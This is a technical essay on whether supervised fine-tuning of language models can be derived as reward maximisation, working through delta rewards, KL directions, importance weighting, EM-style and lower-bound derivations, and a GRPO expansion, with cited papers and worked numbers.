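# Is supervised fine-tuning a special case of reward maximisation? The delta-reward derivation and where it fails

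## What supervised fine-tuning and reward maximisation each optimise

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which developers train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus. Post-training then teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions or solve problems, mainly through two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), they score the model's own responses with a number called a reward and train the model to produce responses that score well. Labs usually run SFT before RL.

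A common argument is that SFT is just RL with a reward given only for reproducing the given response exactly. If that were fully true, choosing between demonstrations and rewards would only mean choosing a reward function, and any theorem about RL would also apply to SFT. Any difference between the resulting models would have to come from the reward, and the differences can be large. In *Lecture 10*, a set of slides from a course on post-training, Lambert reports a navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025), who trained models on absolute directions (north, east) and tested them on relative ones (left, right). Accuracy on the relative directions rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after RL but fell to 1.3% after SFT.

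Judging the argument takes a precise statement of what each method optimises, and then a decision about what "special case" is supposed to mean.

### The loss on demonstrations

A prompt $x$ and a response $y$ are both sequences of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate a response, it samples a token, appends it, and repeats until it samples a special end token. The model therefore assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every complete response, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. RL researchers call this distribution the policy, and the term also applies in SFT. A demonstration $y^*$ is the response that the training data give for a prompt.

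SFT minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the demonstrations, averaged over the $N$ pairs of prompt and demonstration in the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y^*_i \mid x_i)$$

The loss on a demonstration is zero when the policy gives it probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

In practice the computation runs token by token. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on all the tokens before it, a factorisation that *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out in full. For a demonstration of $T$ tokens, the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

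$$-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = -\log \pi_\theta(y^*_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^*_2 \mid x, y^*_1) - \dots - \log \pi_\theta(y^*_T \mid x, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{T-1})$$

If the tokens of a three-token demonstration get probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole response has probability 0.36. Its loss is −ln 0.36 = 1.02, which equals the sum of the token losses, 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 (all logarithms here and below are natural). Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) write their SFT objective for whole responses in *Select and Improve* and note that it corresponds to the standard token-level loss.

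Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each token given the demonstrated earlier tokens $y^*_{<t}$, even where it would have written something else. Because the model generates nothing during SFT, it never has to continue from its own mistakes.

### Expected reward and its gradient

In RL the dataset needs prompts but no responses. A reward function $r(x,y)$ assigns a number to any response, for instance 1 if the final answer to a maths problem is right and 0 if it is wrong. The objective is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy, taken over $N$ prompts and with each possible response weighted by its probability:

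$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\sum_{y} r(x_i,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x_i)$$

$\theta$ appears in different places in the two formulas. The SFT loss averages over fixed responses, and $\theta$ appears inside the quantity being averaged. In $J$, the reward for each response is fixed, and $\theta$ determines how likely that response is to be sampled.

The two methods also draw on different information. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, compare RL to walking around with a mobile phone looking for reception. You learn from each reading how good your present spot is, but not where the best spot is or which way to walk. In the supervised version of the task, someone shows you the best spot for a set of example locations.

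To improve $J$ by gradient ascent one needs its derivative with respect to the weights. For a single prompt this takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}\nabla_\theta J &= \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\\ &= \sum_y r(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\\ &= \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]\end{aligned}$$

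The first line uses the fact that $r$ does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient applies only to the policy. The second uses the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, which follows from the chain rule. The third writes the sum as an average under the policy. The sum in the first line runs over every possible response, far too many to list, but we can estimate the average by sampling from the policy.

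*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced REINFORCE, which draws a response from the current policy, obtains its reward, and moves the weights in the direction that makes the response more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward minus a baseline. Williams proved that with a single learning rate the average update equals that learning rate times the gradient of expected reward, though any one update can point in a quite different direction. The baseline, often a running average of past rewards, leaves the average update unchanged because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero under the policy. A good baseline reduces the noise in individual updates, which is worst when rewards are sparse.

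The log-probability in this gradient is a sum over tokens, as it is in the SFT loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on post-training, computes the loss in two lines of code, which add up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, multiply the sum by the advantage (roughly, the reward minus the baseline), average the results and flip the sign. With demonstrations in place of samples and every advantage set to 1, the same lines compute the SFT loss. I suspect that much of the argument's appeal comes from the code being nearly the same.

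### The two directions of KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because it weights the log probability ratios by the distribution on the left. The forward KL has the target on the left and the policy on the right, and the reverse KL swaps them.

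Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B, and the target gives each probability 0.5. The table shows both divergences as the policy's probability of B decreases.

| Policy's probability of B | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0.0001 | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

If the policy drops B altogether, the reverse KL is 0.69 and the forward KL is infinite. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on tuning diffusion models with rewards, explains this term by term. In the forward KL, the penalty for a response that the target supports goes to infinity as the policy's probability for it goes to zero. In the reverse KL, a response with zero probability under the policy contributes nothing. Forward KL is therefore usually called "mass-covering", since it pushes the policy to spread over everything in the target, and reverse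 KL is called "mode-seeking", since it lets the policy concentrate on one good response and leave out the rest.

SFT belongs to the forward direction. Write $\pi_{\mathcal{D}}$ for the distribution of responses in the data and $H$ for its entropy, a measure of how varied those responses are. Lambert expands the divergence and gets

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\mathcal{D}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) - H(\pi_{\mathcal{D}})$$

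The entropy doesn't depend on $\theta$, so minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the forward KL. If each prompt has a single demonstration, $\pi_{\mathcal{D}}$ is a point mass (all the probability on one response), so its entropy is zero and the forward KL equals the NLL.

Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence changes its value greatly when the target is a point mass. Suppose the target is a point mass on A and the policy gives A probability 0.9. The forward KL is 0.11. The reverse KL is infinite because the policy gives some probability to a response that has zero probability under the target, and it stays infinite until the policy's probability of A reaches exactly 1.

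### Reward with a reference model

Plain expected reward is not a KL divergence in either direction. It is a weighted sum of the policy's probabilities, so the best policy puts everything on the highest-scoring response, or divides it in any way among several that tie. That is risky when the reward comes from an imperfect learned model of human preferences, since the highest score may go to something odd. Developers have therefore often subtracted a penalty for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically a frozen copy of the model from before RL. For each prompt the objective becomes

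$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is now the reference model, reweighted by the reward:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

with $Z(x)$ there to make the probabilities sum to 1. Say the reference model gives A probability 0.2 and B 0.8, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives A probability 0.40, with $\beta = 0.5$ it gives 0.65, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it gives 0.9998. If the reference model had given A no probability at all, no finite reward could have brought it back.

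Substituting $\pi_\star$ into the definition of the reverse KL and collecting terms gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\star) = -\frac{1}{\beta}J_\beta(\theta) + \log Z(x)$$

Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as minimising a reverse KL to $\pi_\star$. This divergence is easy to confuse with the penalty, but *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) distinguishes them. The penalty measures distance from the reference model, while the reverse KL measures distance from the reweighted target $\pi_\star$.

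As Lambert notes, this result requires the KL penalty, and many recipes for training reasoning models have dropped it. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. The claim that RL minimises a reverse KL therefore applies to only one family of RL objectives, and much current practice falls outside it.

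### Four senses of "special case"

Two sources draw opposite conclusions from this algebra. A blog post, *Supervised learning and reinforcement learning are the same objective* (2026), argues that both methods minimise a KL divergence to a target and so are one objective "written two ways". Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), has the same two divergences but concludes that SFT and RL optimise "fundamentally different objectives". The two sources don't disagree about the mathematics. The blog post grants that the source of the samples and the direction of the KL differ, and that plain expected reward isn't a KL at all. Given these concessions, and since the table above shows how much the direction can matter, the blog post's argument supports a shared target more than a shared objective.

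Barto and Dietterich make the older and more general claim that any supervised task can be turned into an RL task by converting the loss into a reward, with small losses mapping to large rewards. They add that it is unclear why anyone would want to, since the RL problem is harder, and that there is no general way to convert an RL task into a supervised one. Their conversion works directly for a loss computed from an output, such as 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. But the NLL depends on the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which can't be read off a single sampled response. So their observation doesn't settle whether SFT, with the NLL as its loss, is a case of reward maximisation.

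"Special case" could mean any of four things:

1. *The same best policy.* Some reward exists for which the policy that minimises the SFT loss also maximises expected reward. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, make a relative of this claim: SFT and preference-learning methods such as DPO share one "optimal policy-reward subspace".
2. *The same objective value.* The two objectives agree at every policy, up to sign and a constant. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, claim less than their title suggests, namely that SFT maximises a lower bound on the RL objective when rewards are sparse. A lower bound can rise while the quantity above it stays where it was.
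3. *The same gradient.* At any setting of the weights, both methods push the model in the same direction and equally hard. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite the SFT gradient to look like a policy gradient, with an additional factor of $1/\pi_\theta$, and call the result "solely" a theoretical lens. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, take over the same rewriting and go further, concluding that training with both objectives "ultimately collapses to the RL objective".
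4. *The same training procedure.* Both methods need the same data and carry out the same steps. Jiang and colleagues themselves put the usual dividing line here, with SFT learning from expert-written pairs and RL from the model's own generations.

Success in one sense doesn't imply success in the others. For example, a probability $p$ and its logarithm are both largest at $p = 1$, but at $p = 0.01$ their values are 0.01 and −4.6, and their slopes are 1 and 100. Equal gradients at every setting of the weights would be much stronger evidence than a shared maximum, since two fixed objectives with the same gradient everywhere can differ only by a constant. That inference requires the reward to stay fixed as the weights change, but a "reward" that contains $1/\pi_\theta$ changes with them.

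## Deriving the equivalence step by step

The argument gives a reward of 1 for a response identical to the demonstration and 0 for every other response. As a formula, this delta reward is $r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$, where the bold 1 is an indicator: it equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. For one prompt, every term of the expected reward except one is then zero:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

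The expected reward is the probability of the demonstration, but SFT maximises the logarithm of that probability, so the argument taken literally does not produce the SFT objective. Most published derivations recover the logarithm, and each makes a trade-off to do so.

### What the missing logarithm changes

The logarithm is an increasing function, so any weights that maximise $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ also maximise $\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, even if the model is too small to give the demonstration probability 1. For a single demonstration, both objectives therefore have the same best policy.

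Their gradients differ. Applying the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ again gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

which is the SFT update multiplied by the demonstration's current probability.

Suppose a policy has only three possible responses, A, B and C. It computes their probabilities from three scores called logits, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials (the softmax function). A is the demonstration, and the policy gives it probability 0.01. The derivative of $\log\pi(\text{A})$ with respect to A's logit is $1-\pi(\text{A})$, and with respect to each other response's logit it is minus that response's probability. For a single token, *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient of the loss, $-\log\pi$, as $\pi - e_y$, where $e_y$ is a list of zeros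 with a 1 at the demonstrated token.

| | A (demonstrated) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| SFT update to the logit | +0.99 | −0.69 | −0.30 |
| Expected-reward update to the logit | +0.0099 | −0.0069 | −0.0030 |

A step of size 1 along the SFT update raises A's probability from 0.01 to 0.045. The same step along the expected-reward update raises it to 0.0102.

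The two updates point the same way, so with one demonstration and very small steps, gradient ascent takes the model along the same path under either objective, but at speeds that can differ greatly. With just two responses, each with its own logit, continuous-time gradient ascent has an exact solution. A demonstration that starts at probability 0.01 reaches 0.5 after 2.8 units of time under the SFT objective and after 54 units under expected reward. For a very small starting probability $p$, the SFT time grows like $\log(1/p)$ and the expected-reward time like $1/p$.

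Real demonstrations start with probabilities much lower than 0.01. If a model gives each token of a 200-token response probability 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-60}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. SFT learns easily from such a demonstration, while gradient ascent on the expected delta reward would leave the model unchanged.

In classification, where the "response" is a single label, the average probability of the correct label is called expected accuracy. *On Expected Accuracy* (2019) compared it with log-likelihood as a training objective, focusing on a "leaky" version. Training on the leaky version gave better results than log-likelihood for logistic regression, multilayer perceptrons and recurrent sequence taggers, and about equal results for convolutional and tree-structured networks. The two objectives therefore aren't interchangeable in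 practice, and log-likelihood isn't always better. But a classifier chooses among relatively few labels, so the factor $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ rarely gets nearly as small as it does for a long text.

No fixed reward can make expected reward match the SFT objective, so recovering that objective requires changing something other than the reward values. For any fixed reward, expected reward is a weighted sum of probabilities, so a policy halfway between two others earns exactly the average of what they earn. Log-probability doesn't average this way. If one policy gives the demonstration probability 0.01 and another gives it 0.99, the policy halfway between them gives it 0.5. The log-probability under that policy is −0.69, while the average of the other two log-probabilities is −2.31.

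### Taking the log of expected reward

The bluntest repair is to put the logarithm in by hand and maximise $\log J$ in place of $J$. For one demonstration the match is complete:

$$\log J(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

The gradient matches too, since $\nabla\log J = \nabla J / J$. In the example, dividing by $J = 0.01$ multiplies the small update by 100 and gives back (0.99, −0.69, −0.30).

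After taking the logarithm, the objective is no longer an expected reward, as it is in RL. The mean reward of a few sampled responses is an unbiased estimate of the expected reward $J$, but the logarithm of that mean is a biased estimate of $\log J$, and it is undefined if none of the responses earns a reward. With more than one prompt, averaging over prompts before taking the logarithm also gives a different objective from averaging afterwards.

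Some RL methods do maximise the log of an expectation. *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction* (Tan, Hu and colleagues, 2018) discusses softmax policy gradient, a 2017 method whose objective is $\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[e^{R(y)}]$. This equals the SFT objective if $e^{R}$ is 1 for the demonstration and 0 for everything else. But $e^R = 0$ requires $R = -\infty$, so this reward is not the delta reward of the original argument.

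### Inserting an importance weight

Another approach leaves the objectives alone and rewrites the SFT gradient until it looks like a policy gradient. Write $g(y)$ for the gradient of the log-probability of a response $y$, so that the SFT update is $g(y^*)$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}g(y^*) &= \sum_y \mathbf{1}[y=y^*]\,g(y)\\ &= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,g(y)\\ &= \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,g(y)\right]\end{aligned}$$

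In the first line, we write a single term as a sum in which all the other terms are zero. In the second, we multiply and divide by the policy's probability. In the third, we rewrite the sum as an average over responses sampled from the policy. The result has the form of the policy gradient, with $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ in place of the reward.

Wu and colleagues use this rewriting. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) repeats it and concludes from it that SFT "can be viewed as a special case of RL".

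The identity is correct at every setting of the weights. The trouble lies in calling the fraction a reward. In the example it is worth 100 for response A at the start of training, 2 once A's probability has reached 0.5, and 1 at the end, so it depends on the policy that it is supposed to be judging. If one treats it as an ordinary reward and works out its expected value, the probabilities cancel:

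$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} = 1$$

Every policy that gives the demonstration any probability scores exactly 1, so the gradient is zero. To get the SFT gradient, one must compute the weight $1/\pi_\theta$ from the current parameters, treat it as a constant while differentiating, and recompute it after the update. Li and colleagues use a similar construction for single tokens and accurately describe it as "a gradient surrogate, not necessarily an equality of scalar objectives". The objective being maximised therefore changes after every update. The fixed objective with that gradient is log-likelihood, which the derivation started from.

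Both Wu and colleagues and Gan and colleagues also use the identity to argue that large gradients explain why SFT generalises poorly. They reason that the weight $1/\pi_\theta$ has no upper limit, so unlikely demonstrations cause excessively large gradients, which Gan and colleagues call "gradient explosion".

The example casts doubt on this. A's weight is 100, but its logit update is only 0.99, because the expectation multiplies the weight by A's probability of 0.01. For any single token, no entry of $\pi - e_y$ can exceed 1 in magnitude, however unlikely the token. Updates could become very large if training sampled from the policy and multiplied the rare exact matches by $1/\pi_\theta$, which SFT doesn't do.

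A weaker version of the diagnosis still holds, which is that SFT gives unlikely demonstrations much more weight than expected reward does. Li and colleagues point out that a demonstration may have low probability because the model is uncertain, in which case it may contain something new, or because the model assigns high probability to a good alternative, in which case it may be noisy. SFT corrects the model strongly in both cases.

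### Delta in the data or delta in the reward

Wu and colleagues interpret the indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ in two ways. They first treat it as the expert's distribution over responses, so dividing it by $\pi_\theta$ gives a proper importance weight, the ratio of the expert's probability to the policy's. A few lines later, they regroup the terms, call the indicator the reward, and keep $1/\pi_\theta$ as the weight. The algebra is the same under both interpretations, but they describe different learning problems.

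With the delta in the data, the data distribution is a point mass on the demonstration, and every response has a reward of 1. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary SFT this way. Its general objective weights each response's log-likelihood by its reward, and SFT is the case where every positive reward is 1 and the data distribution is fixed and independent of the model. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly fixes the response to the demonstration, the reward to 1 and the baseline to 0.

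Neither description specifies a reward for responses that don't appear in the data. If those responses also earned 1, every policy would have the same expected reward, so maximising it would not favour any policy over another. Anything the model learned would come from the choice of data.

When the delta is in the reward, we sample responses from the policy and give a reward of 1 only to an exact match with $y^*$, so the expected reward is $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$.

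A baseline tells the two apart. Subtracting one leaves REINFORCE's average update unchanged, but only because the responses are the policy's own. With a fixed demonstration, subtracting a baseline $b$ turns the update into

$$(1-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

which shrinks as $b$ grows, vanishes at $b=1$ and reverses beyond that.

*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* proposes setting $b$ to the model's current probability of success and presents this as a variance-reducing baseline. If success means reproducing the demonstration, the update becomes $(1-\pi_\theta)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which is the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) - \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$. This objective may well be useful, but $b$ is then not a baseline in Williams's sense, because it changes the objective that SFT maximises.

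RL also has a standard correction for learning from responses that come from another source, which multiplies each response's contribution by the ratio of the policy's probability to the source's probability. If the source is a point mass, its probability for the demonstration is 1, and the ratio is $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$. Multiplying the SFT gradient by this ratio gives $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, the gradient of the expected delta reward. In RL terms, SFT is therefore off-policy learning without this correction. At the level of whole responses, the modified loss that Wu and colleagues propose restores the missing ratio.

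Papers often loosely call the indicator a Dirac delta. A Dirac delta is an infinitely tall, infinitely narrow spike with an area of 1, and it makes sense under an integral over a continuous quantity, such as a robot's joint angles. Text is discrete, so expected reward is a sum, and an indicator with the value 1 picks out the demonstration's term. If the demonstration's reward were infinite, every policy that gives it nonzero probability would have infinite expected reward, and no such policy would be better than another.

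An indicator reward fails in a continuous space because a policy with a smooth density has zero probability of matching a demonstration exactly. Its expected reward is therefore zero, however close its outputs come. If the reward is a Dirac delta instead, the expected reward equals the policy's density at the demonstration, which is the continuous counterpart of $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$.

### A reward of minus infinity

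Tan and colleagues give a much more thorough derivation, and they change both the reward and the thing that maximises it. Their framework has two distributions over responses: the policy $\pi_\theta$, and an auxiliary distribution $q$ that can take any shape. The objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(q,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[R(y)\right] - \alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta) + \beta\,H(q)$$

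where $\alpha$ sets how closely $q$ must stay to the policy, $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective favours a spread-out $q$. The expected reward is an average over $q$ and not over the policy.

Training alternates between two steps, in the manner of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm from statistics. The E-step finds the best $q$ for the current policy, and the M-step finds the best policy for that $q$:

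$$\text{E-step:}\quad q(y)\;\propto\;\exp\left\{\frac{\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) + R(y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right\}$$

$$\text{M-step:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The M-step has this form because $\theta$ appears only in the KL term, and minimising $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ over $\theta$ is the same as maximising the log-likelihood of samples from $q$.

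To recover SFT, Tan and colleagues use the minus-infinity variant of the delta reward, which is 1 for the demonstration and $-\infty$ for every other response. They let $\alpha$ approach 0 and set $\beta = 1$. In the E-step, the demonstration gets a weight proportional to $e^1$ and every other response gets $e^{-\infty} = 0$, so $q$ is a point mass on the demonstration. The M-step then maximises $\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, as SFT does. A token-level version gives each prefix of the demonstration a reward equal to the fraction completed, so each correct token of a three-token demonstration adds one third. The first wrong token brings the total to $-\infty$.

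The derivation needs wrong responses to have a reward of minus infinity, rather than the 0 of the ordinary delta reward. With a reward of 0 and the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the E-step for A, B and C gives $q = (0.58, 0.21, 0.21)$, and the M-step would train the policy to produce wrong answers 42% of the time. With a million possible responses, the demonstration's share of $q$ would fall below three in a million. The demonstration's reward of 1 is arbitrary, and Tan and colleagues remark in a footnote that any constant above minus infinity would do. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also hardly matter for this result, since minus infinity divided by any positive number is still minus infinity.

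Substituting the point mass back into the objective shows where the logarithm comes from. The expected reward under $q$ is 1, the entropy is 0, and the KL divergence from a point mass to the policy is $-\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$. This leaves

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 + \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

which is the SFT objective, rescaled by $\alpha$ and shifted by 1. (It also shows why Tan and colleagues keep $\alpha$ slightly above zero. At exactly zero the policy would drop out of the objective.)

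The log-likelihood comes entirely from the KL term, which is the same forward KL that SFT minimises. Maximum likelihood is built into the framework, because the M-step uses it for every choice of reward. The reward only makes $q$ match the training data, and the M-step then fits the policy to $q$.

Removing $q$ and having the policy maximise this reward directly does not work either, because a softmax policy gives every response a positive probability. If any response has a reward of minus infinity, the policy's expected reward is also minus infinity, so a policy that produces the demonstration 99.9999% of the time gets the same expected reward as one that produces random text.

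The construction is still useful for comparing algorithms. For instance, keeping the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but using a graded reward yields reward-augmented maximum likelihood. Tan and colleagues also use it to explain a trade-off. The minus-infinity reward rules out all exploration beyond the training set, which they say makes models brittle, but it makes sampling from $q$ as simple as picking an example from the dataset. With a less restrictive reward, there is usually no easy way to sample from $q$, so the policy has to propose responses, and many of them will be poor.

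### A lower bound on expected reward

The remaining route keeps the ordinary reward and the ordinary policy but replaces the equality with an inequality. Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the distribution that the demonstrations came from, whether that source was a person, another model or an earlier version of the policy. Qin and Springenberg call it the reference policy, but it has a different role from the reference model in KL-penalised RL. Importance sampling turns an average over the policy into an average over $\mu$:

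$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

This requires $\mu$ to give some probability to every response for which the policy could earn a reward. The next step uses the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$, which holds for all positive $u$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Setting $u$ to the ratio inside the brackets, and assuming that rewards are never negative, gives

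$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[r(x,y)\left(1 + \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\mu(y\mid x)\right)\right]$$

Under the delta reward only the demonstration's term is left:

$$\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) \;\ge\; \mu(y^*\mid x)\left[1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)}{\mu(y^*\mid x)}\right]$$

On the right-hand side, $\theta$ appears only in $\mu(y^*\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, which is the SFT objective times a constant. Lowering the SFT loss therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

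*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) works through this derivation line by line for the delta reward. The last step drops the terms that don't depend on $\theta$, leaving the inequality that expected reward is at least a positive constant times the average log-probability of the demonstrations. For text, this holds trivially for any policy, because log-probabilities are never positive and the expected delta reward is never negative. Dropping the constants doesn't affect optimisation, which needs only the gradient, but without them the inequality doesn't show how tight the original bound is.

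With the constants put back, the bound is tight exactly where the policy gives the demonstration the same probability as the source did. The gradients also match there, because the bound's gradient is $\mu(y^*\mid x)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$ and the gradient of expected reward is $\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$. The bound's usefulness depends on the source. The table gives the bound for a source that produces the demonstration 1% of the time and for one that always produces it.

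| Policy's probability of the demonstration (= expected reward) | Bound if the source's probability is 0.01 | Bound if the source's probability is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | −3.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | −1.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.056 | 1 |

A source probability of 0.01 corresponds to a demonstration selected from the model's own samples. The bound is then exact at the start, but by the end of training it guarantees an expected reward of only 0.056 when the true value is 1. Qin and Springenberg note this loosening and modify the loss to counteract it. If the source always writes the same answer, the bound is exact at the end of training but uninformative at the beginning, because its value is −3.61 and a probability is never negative.

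Qin and Springenberg also show that a policy can maximise the bound without maximising the reward. In their example, an agent chooses between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the right lever always gives 1. The data come from an agent that pulls each lever equally often, and the experimenter keeps only the successful pulls, so right pulls outnumber left pulls by two to one. SFT on these data gives a policy that pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and earns 5/6 on average, while always pulling right would earn 1. Qin and Springenberg attribute the shortfall to discarding the failed pulls. The shortfall can't occur under a delta reward for one demonstration, where only one response ever succeeds, but it limits how much of RL theory the bound can transfer to SFT.

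Supervised learning had an earlier version of the same bound. Le Roux (2016), in *Tighter bounds lead to improved classifiers*, considered a classifier that draws its label at random from its predicted probabilities, so that its expected error is one minus the average probability of the correct label. With $K$ possible labels,

$$\text{expected error} \;\le\; \frac{K-1-\log K}{K} + \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\log}}{K}$$

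where $\mathcal{L}_{\log}$ is the usual log-loss. This is the bound above with a uniform source that gives each label probability $1/K$, so it is tight when the classifier gives each correct label probability $1/K$, as pure guessing does. For a perfect classifier, whose error and log-loss are both zero, the guaranteed maximum error is 0.30 with three labels and 0.99 with a thousand. A language model "chooses" among vastly more than a thousand responses, so for whole texts a uniform source would make the bound useless.

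Qin and Springenberg trace the idea back to Dayan and Hinton, who applied expectation–maximisation to RL in 1997, and to reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal introduced for robot control in 2007. Reward-weighted regression fits a policy to recorded behaviour by maximum likelihood, weighting each recorded action by its reward. If the rewards are all 0 or 1, the weights remove the failed examples, and the method becomes SFT on the successful ones. One can also repeat the method, collecting new data from the improved policy so that the bound is tight again at the start of each round. Ordinary SFT is a single round, usually on data that the policy didn't produce.

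### A first-order expansion of GRPO

A recent variant of this derivation starts from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. Its objective multiplies each response's advantage by the ratio $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the responses. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *S-GRPO*, a paper on models that handle both images and text, shrink the group to one response, make that response the demonstration, set its advantage equal to its reward of 1 and remove the KL penalty. They then expand the ratio to first order:

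$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^*\mid x)} \;\approx\; 1 + \log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{old}}(y^*\mid x)$$

The right-hand side is the SFT objective up to a constant. It is also the expression $1+\log u$ from the lower bound, used here as an approximation near $u=1$. The approximation is good while the policy has barely moved. If the demonstration's probability has risen by 10%, the ratio is 1.10 and the expansion gives 1.095, but if it has risen tenfold, the ratio is 10 and the expansion gives 3.3. At the start of an update, when $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are identical, the gradient of the ratio is exactly the SFT gradient.

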